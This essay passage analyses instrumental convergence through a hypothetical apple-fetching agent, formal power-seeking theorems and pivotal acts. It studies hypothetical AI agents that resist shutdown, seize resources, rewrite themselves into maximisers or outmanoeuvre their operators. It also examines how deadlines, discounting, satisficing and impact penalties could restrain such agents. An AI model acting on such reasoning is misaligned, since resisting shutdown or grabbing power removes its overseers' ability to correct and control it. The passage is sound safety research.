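Bostrom also gives an unusual reason why a small goal might restrain an agent. The agent might suspect that it is in a computer simulation whose creators reward cooperation. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would largely ignore this suspicion, because it could make far more of them in a real world than in a simulated one. But an agent that wants only forty-five virtual paperclips could get them just as well in a simulation, so it may cooperate in case it is in one. This restraint depends on the agent having particular beliefs about who might be simulating it and what they want, so it is a fragile basis for safety.

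### Milk as soon as possible

A demand for speed gives the agent a different reason to limit what it does, because extra steps cause delay. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving its own mind, developing new technology or hoarding resources would all delay the delivery, so it would be irrational for the agent to do any of them. Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue, and here the two differ because the pursuit takes time.

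Suppose a trip to the shop takes 20 minutes and succeeds 97% of the time, and the agent immediately makes another trip after a failure. The expected wait is $20/0.97$, or about 20.6 minutes. Preparations that guaranteed success would save about 37 seconds on average, so they are worthwhile only if they take less time than that, and few agents could gather much power so quickly.

This result depends on milk being easy to get. If every shop in the region had run out, seizing a dairy might be the fastest way to get some. Similarly, if a task would take an agent a century with its present computer but ten years with a larger one, the agent would finish sooner by acquiring the larger computer first. A demand for speed also doesn't prevent quick harms, such as taking a bottle from a neighbour's doorstep because it is faster than going to the shop.

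Gallow's example has another weakness, which appears after the milk arrives. Until then, every minute the agent spends on something else delays the delivery. Once the milk is on the table, there is no delivery left to delay, but the agent still can't be certain that it brought milk and not cream, or that it went to the right house. If it made a mistake, correcting it sooner is still better than correcting it later, so $r$ is above zero and another check has some value. The agent could therefore spend years verifying the delivery.

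Gallow offers the case as an example of a desire that gives an agent no reason to gather power, not as a design for a safe AI. To make the example work, he must also assume either that a late repair is worth nothing to the agent or that checking has some downside for it.

### What a deadline stops

Once a deadline passes, the agent can't change whether it succeeded. If the goal is to have an apple on the table at noon, $P(S=1 \mid a)$ is the same for every act $a$ that the agent could take after noon, so $r$ is zero and further checking has no value even if it uses no resources. The agent also has no reason to resist being switched off that afternoon.

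A deadline gives the agent a reason to stop only if no part of the goal continues after it. "Get an apple by noon and keep it safe" gives the agent work to do forever. The designers also have to refer to noon itself, because an agent asked to get an apple before the kitchen clock shows twelve could stop the clock. Even with the right wording, the agent might see a tiny chance that noon hasn't arrived yet. That would give it a slight reason to keep acting, but a small disadvantage to acting would outweigh it.

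An agent with no reason to keep working after a deadline may also have no reason to stop what it has already started. If it rented servers or started other programs before a noon deadline, it gains nothing by shutting them down afterwards, so they may keep running. A designer who wants the agent to clean up has to make cleanup part of the task, with its own deadline.

Until the deadline, the agent has as much reason to improve its chances of success as it would without one. The same deadline offers less protection against a faster agent, which can do more in the time available. Ten minutes is too short for an agent that needs a day to take over other people's machines, but long enough for one that needs nine minutes. A deadline may even encourage drastic preparations, since the agent can't fix a failure afterwards.

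A deadline doesn't limit amounts either. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible by midnight has a strong reason to seize every factory it can before then. Designers therefore need to fix both the amount and the time. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes tasks that an AI can fully complete within limited space, time, and effort. The limit on effort can restrain the agent before the deadline, when the other limits still allow it to use large-scale means.

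Some useful tasks repeat, such as delivering one apple every day. An agent with such a task has a reason not to check each delivery too thoroughly, because if it spends all its resources verifying Monday's apple, it may fail to deliver Tuesday's. But an endless series of deliveries also gives it a lasting reason to survive and secure its supply, so repetition restores much of the incentive that the deadline removed.

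### What if later success is worth less?

A deadline reduces the value of success to zero all at once, whereas *discounting* reduces it gradually. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to the agent now, and each minute of delay multiplies its value by 0.99. A plan that takes 600 minutes longer than another keeps only

$$0.99^{600} \approx 0.0024$$

of the value, or 0.24%. Even if the slower plan were certain to work, the agent would prefer the faster one as long as it had more than a 0.24% chance of success.

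Given the success chances in the three-plan table, the agent would choose the fortified order over the single order only if the fortified order took at most about three minutes longer, and over the triple order only if it took at most half a minute longer. Discounting this steep makes slow preparations for buying an apple pointless, but like a deadline, it doesn't discourage drastic means that are fast.

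Discounting later rewards is less effective when the amount is unlimited, because a large enough reward can make up for the delay. At the same rate, an agent would wait nearly eight days to make $10^{55}$ paperclips instead of making a million now. Light takes over four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so no agent could gather enough matter for that many paperclips in eight days, but it might still do a great deal of damage on Earth.

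Discounting doesn't give the agent a reason to stop checking either. Once the apple seems to have arrived, the agent gains nothing by halting, but it may gain a little by finding and repairing a hidden mistake. Discounting makes that gain smaller but never turns it into a loss. If the agent discounts the drawbacks of acting at the same rate, the balance between drawbacks and gains doesn't change as time passes.

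Bostrom describes using steep discounting to keep an AI cooperative. Its operators would reward it with secret number sequences that it values for their own sake. The first would provide 99% of its maximum possible utility, the second 99% of what remained, and so on. If rebelling always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next reward and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, the AI always cooperates, because later rewards are worth so little. But Bostrom points out that the AI might not trust its operators. They could change their minds, raise their standards or become unable to deliver the rewards, and these risks together might exceed the risk of seizing the sequences. The scheme works only while rebellion is the riskier choice, which is hardest to guarantee with a very capable AI.

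### When good enough is still extreme

A *satisficer* accepts any plan above a set threshold instead of seeking the best one. The term comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who argued that people often choose this way. The threshold has to be achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a simple learner that tries different actions and compares their results with a target level. If the target is too high, the learner never settles down.

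Bostrom considers an AI that stops searching once it finds a plan with a success probability above, say, 95%. Building one ordinary paperclip factory could meet that threshold, but the AI might not consider that plan first. If it first considers carrying out whatever plan has the highest possible probability of success, that also meets the threshold, and the AI has no reason to look for another.

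The three plans for buying an apple have success chances of 0.97, 0.995 and 0.9999. All three meet a threshold of 0.95, but raising it to 0.98 rules out the single order, and raising it to 0.996 leaves only the fortified order. Because the threshold screens plans for reliability and not for how drastic they are, a cautious designer who raises it may rule out the mildest plan first.

Adding an upper limit doesn't solve this. Suppose the agent must keep its chance of success between 95% and 97%. It could carry out the fortified order and then use a random device to destroy the apple 4% of the time, leaving about a 96% chance of success.

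A satisficer's behaviour therefore depends on how it chooses among the acceptable plans. If it considers ordinary purchases first, it will stop at the single order, but then the agent is safe because of the sequence in which it considers plans. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes a design that makes this choice explicit. Designers set a range of acceptable expected results on several measures, and the agent uses separate performance and safety criteria to choose among the policies that meet it. The agent never combines the measures into a single score to maximise. Designers can therefore build in a preference for mild plans, though they still have to specify what counts as mild.

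A satisficer may also turn itself into a maximiser. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that can rewrite itself and needs an expected score above some target. Because a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, becoming a maximiser can't reduce the agent's expected score and may raise it, unless other agents punish maximisers. If meeting the target directly requires a complicated strategy, the agent may find it easier to become a maximiser first and let its new self work out the strategy.

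A commenter on Armstrong's post gives an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to play a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, since they meet her target, so her expected total is 8.5. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will refuse the 9 and take the 10, so her expected total rises to 9.

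The example depends on Sally choosing one step at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she could refuse the 9 without rewriting herself. This may not be very reassuring, since she would then act like a maximiser in this game. But she could still accept less in games where a less ambitious strategy met her target.

Another commenter argues that satisfaction should be part of the utility function. If Sally's utility rises with each paperclip up to 9 and then stops, a tenth adds nothing, and she has no reason to change. Armstrong replies that such an agent is a maximiser with a limited utility function. That seems right, and it means that Sally would still have the over-verification problem, since she would gain from becoming surer that she has 9 paperclips. But the limit does protect her against one kind of gamble. A satisficer that needs an *expected* 9 paperclips would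 accept a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$, because the average is 10, while an agent that doesn't value paperclips beyond the ninth would reject it.

If a satisficer can meet its target without changing, becoming a maximiser is only one acceptable option, so "want" is too strong a word for Armstrong's general argument. The problem is that the threshold doesn't rule that option out. Even an agent that can't rewrite itself might build a separate maximiser to do the job, and one commenter warns that the new agent might continue after its creator was satisfied.

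Designers can combine these limits to cover each other's gaps. With both a fixed amount and a deadline, the agent gains nothing by exceeding the amount or by checking after the deadline. The slightly better chance of success that made the fortified order attractive is the hardest incentive to remove. Of the limits in the table, only a penalty for acting directly counters it, and only if the penalty is large enough and increases with the scale of the means.

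| Limit | Getting more than was asked | Slow preparations | Fast, drastic preparations | Checking after apparent success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a fixed amount | Removes the appetite but allows spares | Does not block | Does not block | Does not block |
| Exactly a fixed amount | Blocks | Does not block | Does not block | Does not block |
| As soon as possible | Does not block | Blocks if a quick way exists | Does not block | Does not block |
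| Deadline | Blocks only after the deadline | Blocks if they finish too late | Does not block | Blocks after the deadline |
| Steep discounting | Blocks if the gain takes too long | Mostly blocks | Does not block | Weakens but does not block |
| Satisficing threshold | Makes unnecessary but allows | Makes unnecessary if a mild plan passes | Makes unnecessary if a mild plan passes | Makes unnecessary but allows |
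| Cost that grows with the means | Blocks if the gain is smaller than the cost | Blocks if the gain is smaller than the cost | Blocks if the gain is smaller than the cost | Blocks once the remaining doubt is small |

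## Do the formal results show that most goals favour gaining power?

Instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals, so a calculation about one apple can't establish it, and Arbital's 90% test relies on what seems likely. Since 2015, several researchers have tried to replace such guesses with proofs, and a few philosophers have criticised the conclusions people draw from those proofs. The critics mostly accept the mathematics, but they dispute what "most goals" means and what a result about most goals implies for an agent whose designers chose its goal.

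### One end state against three

Suppose an agent must choose between two passages. The left one leads only to end state A, while the right one lets it choose among B, C and D. It stays in whichever end state it reaches. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw a value for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the right with probability 3/4. With 99 end states on the right, the probability is 99%. The agent doesn't need to value having options to go right, because the end state it wants most is usually there.

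The advantage of going right comes from being able to choose among B, C and D. If the roll of a die determines which one the agent gets, going right is worth the average of their values. As long as the distribution is symmetric, that average is as likely to be below A's value as above it. The end states also have to differ in ways the agent cares about. If it always values B, C and D alike, they count as a single end state, and the probability that going right is better falls to 1/2.

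A narrow goal violates another assumption, that values come from a continuous distribution and so almost never tie. An agent that wants only an apple gives every end state a value of either 1 or 0. Suppose each end state has a 90% chance of containing an apple. Then the two sides are equally good about 90% of the time, almost always because both have an apple, so going right usually gains the agent nothing. The right side is better about 10% of the time and the left about 0.1%.

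### What Turner and colleagues prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) generalises the fork. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward. An agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A *policy* specifies the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy yields the largest total discounted reward.

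Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. As Thorstad restates their definition, the power of a state $s$ is

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the total that an optimal policy collects from $s$ onward, and the average is over the reward functions $R$ that the agent might have. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent receives the current reward whatever it does next, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the left passage has power 1/2, the expected reward at A, and the right passage has power 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws.

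The theorems rely on a symmetry in the environment, not on a uniform distribution. If we swap the labels of the two passages and the labels of A and B, everything the agent could do on the left becomes something it could do on the right. The right side therefore contains a copy of the left, but the left can't contain a copy of the right because it has only one end state. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state's possibilities contain a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power under most reward functions. If the agent also has no other way to reach either side, moving to the larger side tends to be optimal.

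"Most" has a technical meaning here, which comes from taking any assignment of rewards to states and considering every way of reshuffling it. If we ignore the passages and give the end states rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1, then 18 of the 24 possible arrangements put the 10 on the right. The general theorem is weaker than this example, since it guarantees only that at least as many reshufflings favour the larger side as favour the smaller one.

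The result matters for safety because designers often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, as A does. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, each with several states to move between. Most reshufflings favour entering a room. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises the guaranteed minimum in a toy environment of this kind from half of the reshufflings to three-quarters. They suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

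*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, argues that most goals favour gaining power because of symmetries in the environment. But the theorems describe optimal policies, so a separate chapter extends the theory to policies that AI systems learn.

### Is power worth pursuing?

As Gallow's example of the milk-fetching agent showed, something useful may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. Some people have told him that a superintelligence could acquire power with few drawbacks. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there are few is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good reply when the desires are unknown, but it does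 not help with an agent that we have stipulated wants only an apple, because the only drawback a plan can have for that agent is a lower chance of getting one.

To test whether most agents would pursue power, Gallow imagines an agent with random desires. He assumes that the agent's expected satisfaction is the same for every possible world, that its actual satisfaction is as likely to be above that level by a given amount as below it by the same amount, and that learning how much it likes some worlds gives us no information about how much it likes the others. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is seizing a power station.

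He does find three weaker biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act that might lead to many worlds is worth an average of their values, and averages vary less than single values do. The value of an act with a predictable result is therefore more spread out, which makes it more likely to be the best available (and also more likely to be the worst). If the values follow a normal distribution, the spread is proportional to

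$$\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that act $A$ leads to world $W$. This is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for an even chance between two worlds and about 0.58 for an even chance among three. The bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses three such acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance, and improving one's own mind may leave more, because the agent can't predict what its improved self will do.

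The agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can choose between two prizes, but changing its desires would ensure that it takes the first. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever prize it now prefers. If the value it places on each outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three, even if it also cares about whether they change.

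The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, as at the original fork. Gallow shows that this is not a bias towards survival. He imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Nearly all of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires that picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play. He also doubts that removing humans would leave an agent with more choices, since other people's decisions tend to force it to make decisions.

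Gallow concludes that these biases give at most weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. A bias can also make one choice more likely than another while leaving both unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to pick either.

The best reply is that Gallow's random desires look nothing like a narrow goal. He lets the agent care about everything, including which act it performed, so a world where it bought an apple normally and one where it seized a power station to get the apple can have unrelated values, whereas an apple-only agent gives both a value of 1. Gallow's own work shows that this difference matters. If an agent cares only about results, and every result has an act that would bring it about for certain, then no desires could make a gamble better than all of the certain acts. He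 sets such cases aside because real agents may care how they spend their time. An agent calculating digits of pi, for example, might not want to stop to take over the world. That is reasonable when we know nothing about an agent's desires, but it excludes agents that care only about results, which are the ones that make the apple case alarming.

### How much power can be ranked?

Gallow also objects that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. If power is the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful in the same way as free birthday candles. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds with definitions that do not mention the agent's ends.

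He identifies an agent's power with the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly generated goals. He assumes that swapping the values of any two outcomes leaves a utility function just as likely as before, that no range of utility functions is excluded, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent to everything. Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

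A goal is *weakly* convergent if such an agent is always at least as likely to choose the option that ranks higher by that goal as the one that ranks lower. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. The results depend on what counts as having more power.

| What the stronger position offers | Convergence | What a random agent does |
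|---|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and others | Strict | Is more likely to choose it |
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| The same as the first row, but only after relabelling outcomes | Weak | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| The same as the second row, but only after relabelling outcomes | Strict | Is more likely to choose it |

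Survival usually fits the first row. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, and a living agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information also fits the first row loosely, since an agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power might fit the second row if they help with every possible end, though Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so few fit the first two rows exactly.

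These results are more than a way of breaking ties. In the second row, an agent will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position, provided that the risk is small enough. Suppose the apple agent can get an apple with probability 0.995 by ordering from three shops, or can try for a position from which its chance would be 0.9999. If the attempt fails, with probability $p$, it gets no apple. The attempt is worthwhile only if

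$$(1-p)\times 0.9999 > 0.995$$

so the agent will tolerate a risk of just under 0.5%. In a famine that cut the chance of an ordinary purchase to 1%, it would tolerate a risk of almost 99%. If it could already be certain of an apple, it would accept no risk at all. The second row wouldn't apply either, because nothing can expand its options in the direction of the apple.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can be convergent. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one position, it can veto any one of them, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In another, it can favour any one of them, giving that outcome a 1/2 chance and the rest 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth is certain to get one it likes in the first position, but has only a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that likes just one outcome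 has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second. Each position is more powerful for one kind of agent, so which of them a random agent will probably choose depends on how we generate its goals. The apple agent could be of either kind. When nearly every outcome includes an apple, it wants to veto one that doesn't, but in a famine, when few do, it wants to favour one that does.

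Tarsney argues that his negative result matters less as an agent approaches *absolute power*, the ability to make any outcome certain. Whatever its goal, an agent that maximises expected utility can be in no better position than that. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or pursuing power would greatly set back its goal. He thinks the convergence results may predict little where no one can hope for that much power, as among humans today.

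The result also reflects our ignorance of the agent's utility function. If we know it, we can rank every position by the highest expected utility the agent could get from there. With a stated goal like the apple, we can therefore compare any two positions, but only if we know what the agent could do from each.

An agent can also have power over outcomes without taking power away from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

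### Pursuing power to the point of catastrophe

Thorstad requires an argument for catastrophe to establish *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Plain *Goal Pursuit* does not specify how much power they would seek. The same requirement applies to the theorems. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems most directly support the claim that agents would avoid shutdown, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also gather resources at others' expense. An agent with a great deal of power in their sense is well placed to achieve its goal, which might be to save the whales.

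One reply is that other formal work deals with resources directly. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. The model divides a universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent indifferent to a region loses nothing by taking resources from it, as long as this yields at least as many resources as it uses up. If those resources would improve a region the agent does care about, all of its best strategies take resources from the first region. Even an agent that cares about the first region will take them if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

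This result starts from an agent's actual preferences, so it applies more directly to the apple example than a count of goals does. The apple-only agent is indifferent to everything outside the kitchen. If more resources would raise its chance of success, it takes them whenever no other plan works as well. Once nothing can raise that chance further, the agent is indifferent between taking more resources and leaving them alone.

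Thorstad finds it plausible but not surprising that an agent would use up things it cares little about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans every morning. The designers in this model choose how much the agent cares about the region where humans live. If they made it care a great deal, it would take resources from elsewhere to benefit that region. The theorem therefore doesn't predict catastrophe by itself, but designers would still have to convey what matters to humans, and a single stated outcome does that badly.

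In the 2024 paper he also objects that the theorems treat an agent intelligent enough to overpower humanity as unsophisticated enough for a simple reinforcement-learning model to describe. Tarsney's results partly avoid this objection because they apply to any agent that maximises expected utility, however sophisticated its values. Tarsney acknowledges that expected-utility maximisation is still a substantial assumption, and that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such.

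### Why count goals that the agent doesn't have?

Thorstad's objection to the counting itself matters most for a narrow goal. Reshuffling an agent's rewards produces different agents with different goals. For example, an agent that wants an apple on the table can become one that wants a flooded kitchen. An agent acts on its own values, so we learn little about what it will do from the values of the reshuffled agents.

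Thorstad doubts that the count shows how easily the agent could have turned out differently. If he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the numbers gives a man who prefers robbery, but it isn't a matter of luck that he prefers to help. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes most reshufflings favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, an agent that learned its values from reasonably good training would not have received them at random.

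In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Tadepalli reply by speculating that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, and that most settings would therefore produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond what they have proved. The proportion of other goals that favour power is irrelevant if training reliably produces the goal its designers intended, but it matters a great deal if training often misses that goal more or less at random. The theorems do not model training, so they don't show which is true.

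Thorstad also gives an example in which the counting argument leads to an absurd conclusion. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other rooms, so most reshufflings favour entering it. Either designers can make most agents harmless by building a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but it implies that counting states is not a good guide to what the agent values.

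A defender can reply that we should count only differences the agent cares about. This seems right, and it is why the three end states on the right of the fork had to differ. But then we need to know something about the agent's goal, and the count was supposed to work without that. Dreamland has no apples, so the apple agent has no reason to go there before it has an apple, however many sheep there are.

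### Better than which alternative?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin challenges a step that comes before any of the theorems. Sharadin reads Bostrom as arguing that an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes its goals, and that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Whether this is true depends on what it means to *promote* a goal.

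If an act promotes a goal by making success more likely, we need a baseline to compare it with, and two possible baselines fail. The first is doing nothing. Suppose a job applicant will be hired only if he leaves the committee alone. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't be more likely to succeed than itself. The second is the chance of success beforehand. Suppose an academic will probably publish regularly, which gives him a 95% chance of tenure, but might publish only occasionally, which gives him 75%, and has a small chance of publishing nothing. His overall chance beforehand is about 91%, so publishing occasionally would count as working against his goal, which Sharadin finds absurd.

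Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. But then "acquiring resources promotes almost any goal" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify the alternative. He argues that the case for Bostrom's premise fails on this account, and also on the main rival view, which explains promotion by fit instead of probability. He suspects that if agents do have such reasons to acquire resources, the reasons are very weak.

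Decision theory suggests a reply to Sharadin, though Tarsney does not offer it as one. An agent that maximises expected utility compares each plan with its alternatives, so it doesn't need a general notion of promotion. The apple agent made this kind of comparison when it chose the fortified order over the triple order, and Tarsney's proofs also compare one position with another. Sharadin's argument therefore doesn't show that the apple agent would be modest, but it does show that a general claim about resources has to specify what else the agent could do. Those alternatives vary from one situation to another, as they did when the apple agent could prepay three shops.

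### From most goals to one goal

A claim about most goals is not enough to predict what an agent will do with one particular goal. If the only apple is at A, the apple agent goes left, even though three-quarters of agents with random values go right. If the only apple is at C, it goes right because the apple is there, regardless of how many end states are on that side.

Whether an agent has a reason to resist shutdown also depends on its situation. Suppose its goal is to have an apple on the table at noon, and at eleven its owner reaches for the off switch. If the agent hasn't ordered the apple yet, it would probably fail if switched off, so it has a reason to resist. If a courier is already on the way and needs nothing more from the agent, being switched off makes no difference. If the owner would go to the shop herself once the agent was off, and her chance of success is 99.9% compared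 with 97% for the agent's own order, the agent's best plan is to let her switch it off. The goal is the same in all three cases, and reshuffling the agent's rewards would not distinguish them. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing whether it has placed the order, what the courier still needs and how reliable the owner is.

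## How is a pivotal act like buying an apple, and how is it unlike?

Buying an apple is easy because growers, shops and couriers have already done the difficult parts. Researchers who hope to give a powerful AI one limited job usually have in mind something that nobody has ever done, so the AI couldn't buy the result from an existing supplier.

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what that job would have to accomplish. Yudkowsky expected developers to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, and then learn how to scale it up to dangerous levels. In his best case, only a few groups would have it for the next three months to two years. After that, too many people would have a system that destroys the world if someone turns its intelligence up far enough. One of the first groups would have to use its AI to prevent this, which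 would be a pivotal act. He knew of no such act that people could carry out unaided; if there were one, they could do it now.

His usual example is an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines and uses them only to melt every GPU, the kind of chip on which developers train AI. He uses the example to indicate how much power a pivotal act needs, not to propose doing it. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, which would be easier to align an AI to do but politically unacceptable. Arbital's *Pivotal act* uses the term more widely, for good events that settle a win or make one much more likely. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that most people learned the term from context and never read the definition, which warns against stretching it.

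### Why look for the least dangerous task?

A group with an AI this capable could ask it for far more than a pause in everyone else's work. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, argues that the group should ask for as little as possible, because a slightly more powerful AI is slightly more dangerous. He wants the first AGI to carry out the least dangerous plan that stops later ones from destroying the world. He judges a plan by how dangerous the AI's thinking would have to be, not by how risky the physical steps look.

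This can rank a milder-sounding task as the more dangerous one. Ngo suggested that the AI could speed up research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. That sounds much milder than releasing nanomachines, and Ngo thought that solving intellectual problems might be safer than bringing about outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that alignment research was more dangerous, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

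The task can't be too easy either. Yudkowsky remarked that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. He also imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a difficult claim in number theory. In that world, he would try to build a theorem-proving AI that combined a huge store of shallow patterns with a lot of search, and he thought this might work without producing anything that could take over the world. But he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of mathematics. His *AGI Ruin* says more generally that there is no visible way for everyone to retreat to safe, weak problems.

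### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky's *strawberry problem* sets a goal about as small as the apple errand but vastly harder to achieve. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else. The strawberries must be identical down to their cells, but not necessarily their molecules. This goal is narrow in amount, place and subject matter, but the AI couldn't buy a cell-by-cell copy of a strawberry, so it would have to invent a way to make one.

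Each part of the problem has a purpose. Copying the cells requires great capability, producing strawberries rather than something else shows that the designers can direct that capability, and doing nothing afterwards shows that the AI will stop. A pivotal act would require similar capability and control, with much more at stake.

"Do nothing else" can't be taken literally, since the atoms for the second strawberry have to come from somewhere. A more workable version gives the AI a room or even a stadium full of materials and requires it to leave the world outside alone. Some critics still find the task misleading, because an AI that cared about people might fail it by stepping in to save lives, so failure wouldn't prove that an AI was dangerous. This is a fair objection to using the task as a test of good values, but the task still works as an example of a small goal that is hard to reach.

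### What the goals have in common

An apple on the table, a copied strawberry and a world without GPUs are all single outcomes, and none of them mentions means. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, express this property mathematically. Let $a$ be the agent's early actions, $s$ the state of the world some time later and $g$ whether the agent achieved its goal. A goal about outcomes satisfies

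$$MI(a; g \mid s) \leq \epsilon$$

where $MI$ is mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing reveals about another, and $\epsilon$ is a very small number. In other words, once we know how the world turned out, finding out what the agent did tells us almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. A melted GPU, for example, counts the same whether its owner agreed or not.

Limiting the amount also does little to make a hard task easier. Yudkowsky pointed out to Ngo that asking someone in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine isn't very different from asking for millions. Almost all of the work goes into the first one, which requires centuries of chemistry and biology. An agent asked for a fixed amount has no reason to make extra, but it still needs whatever abilities the first copy requires.

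### What an apple buyer can take for granted

Someone buying an apple relies on abilities that other people have already developed, and everyone in the supply chain gains from the sale. An AI copying a strawberry has to develop its own abilities, but nobody has much reason to stop it. An AI that set out to melt every GPU would also need new abilities, and chip owners, governments and rival developers would resist it.

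Opponents of a pivotal act can adapt to what the AI does, unlike an obstacle such as a closed road. To succeed, the AI would have to be good at predicting and outmanoeuvring people who are trying to stop it, and those skills would work just as well against its own operators. Yudkowsky compared this to a system that learns to drive red cars very well and so has nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones, even if it never does. The comparison is a persuasive argument that the AI would be able to turn on its operators, but it doesn't show that the AI would want to. Yudkowsky allowed that one could try to build a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses.

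The goal of a pivotal act can also be broad. Its success condition can cover the whole planet, and the result has to last, since people can manufacture more GPUs. An agent told to prevent dangerous AI for as long as possible has the same kind of goal as the agent guarding a button, and an agent told to melt *every* GPU could keep searching for any it had missed. Designers could set a time limit and allow for some missed chips, but the goal would still be about a large part of the world. The strawberry example is therefore a better test of whether a narrow goal can lead to large means, because the goal itself includes no large effects.

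### The same weights on a harder task

In the apple table, even the simplest plan worked 97% of the time, so the drastic plan could add little. Now suppose the task is hard and the two modest plans each succeed only 5% of the time. The drastic plan still succeeds with probability 0.9999 and disturbs the world by 1,000 units. As before, the agent subtracts $w$ from a plan's chance of success for each unit of disturbance. All the numbers are invented.

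| Plan | Chance of success | Disturbance | Score if $w = 0.0001$ | Score if $w = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First modest plan | 0.05 | 0 units | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second modest plan | 0.05 | 2 units | 0.0498 | 0.048 |
| Large plan | 0.9999 | 1,000 units | 0.8999 | −0.0001 |

The large plan wins unless

$$w > \frac{0.9999 - 0.05}{1000} \approx 0.00095$$

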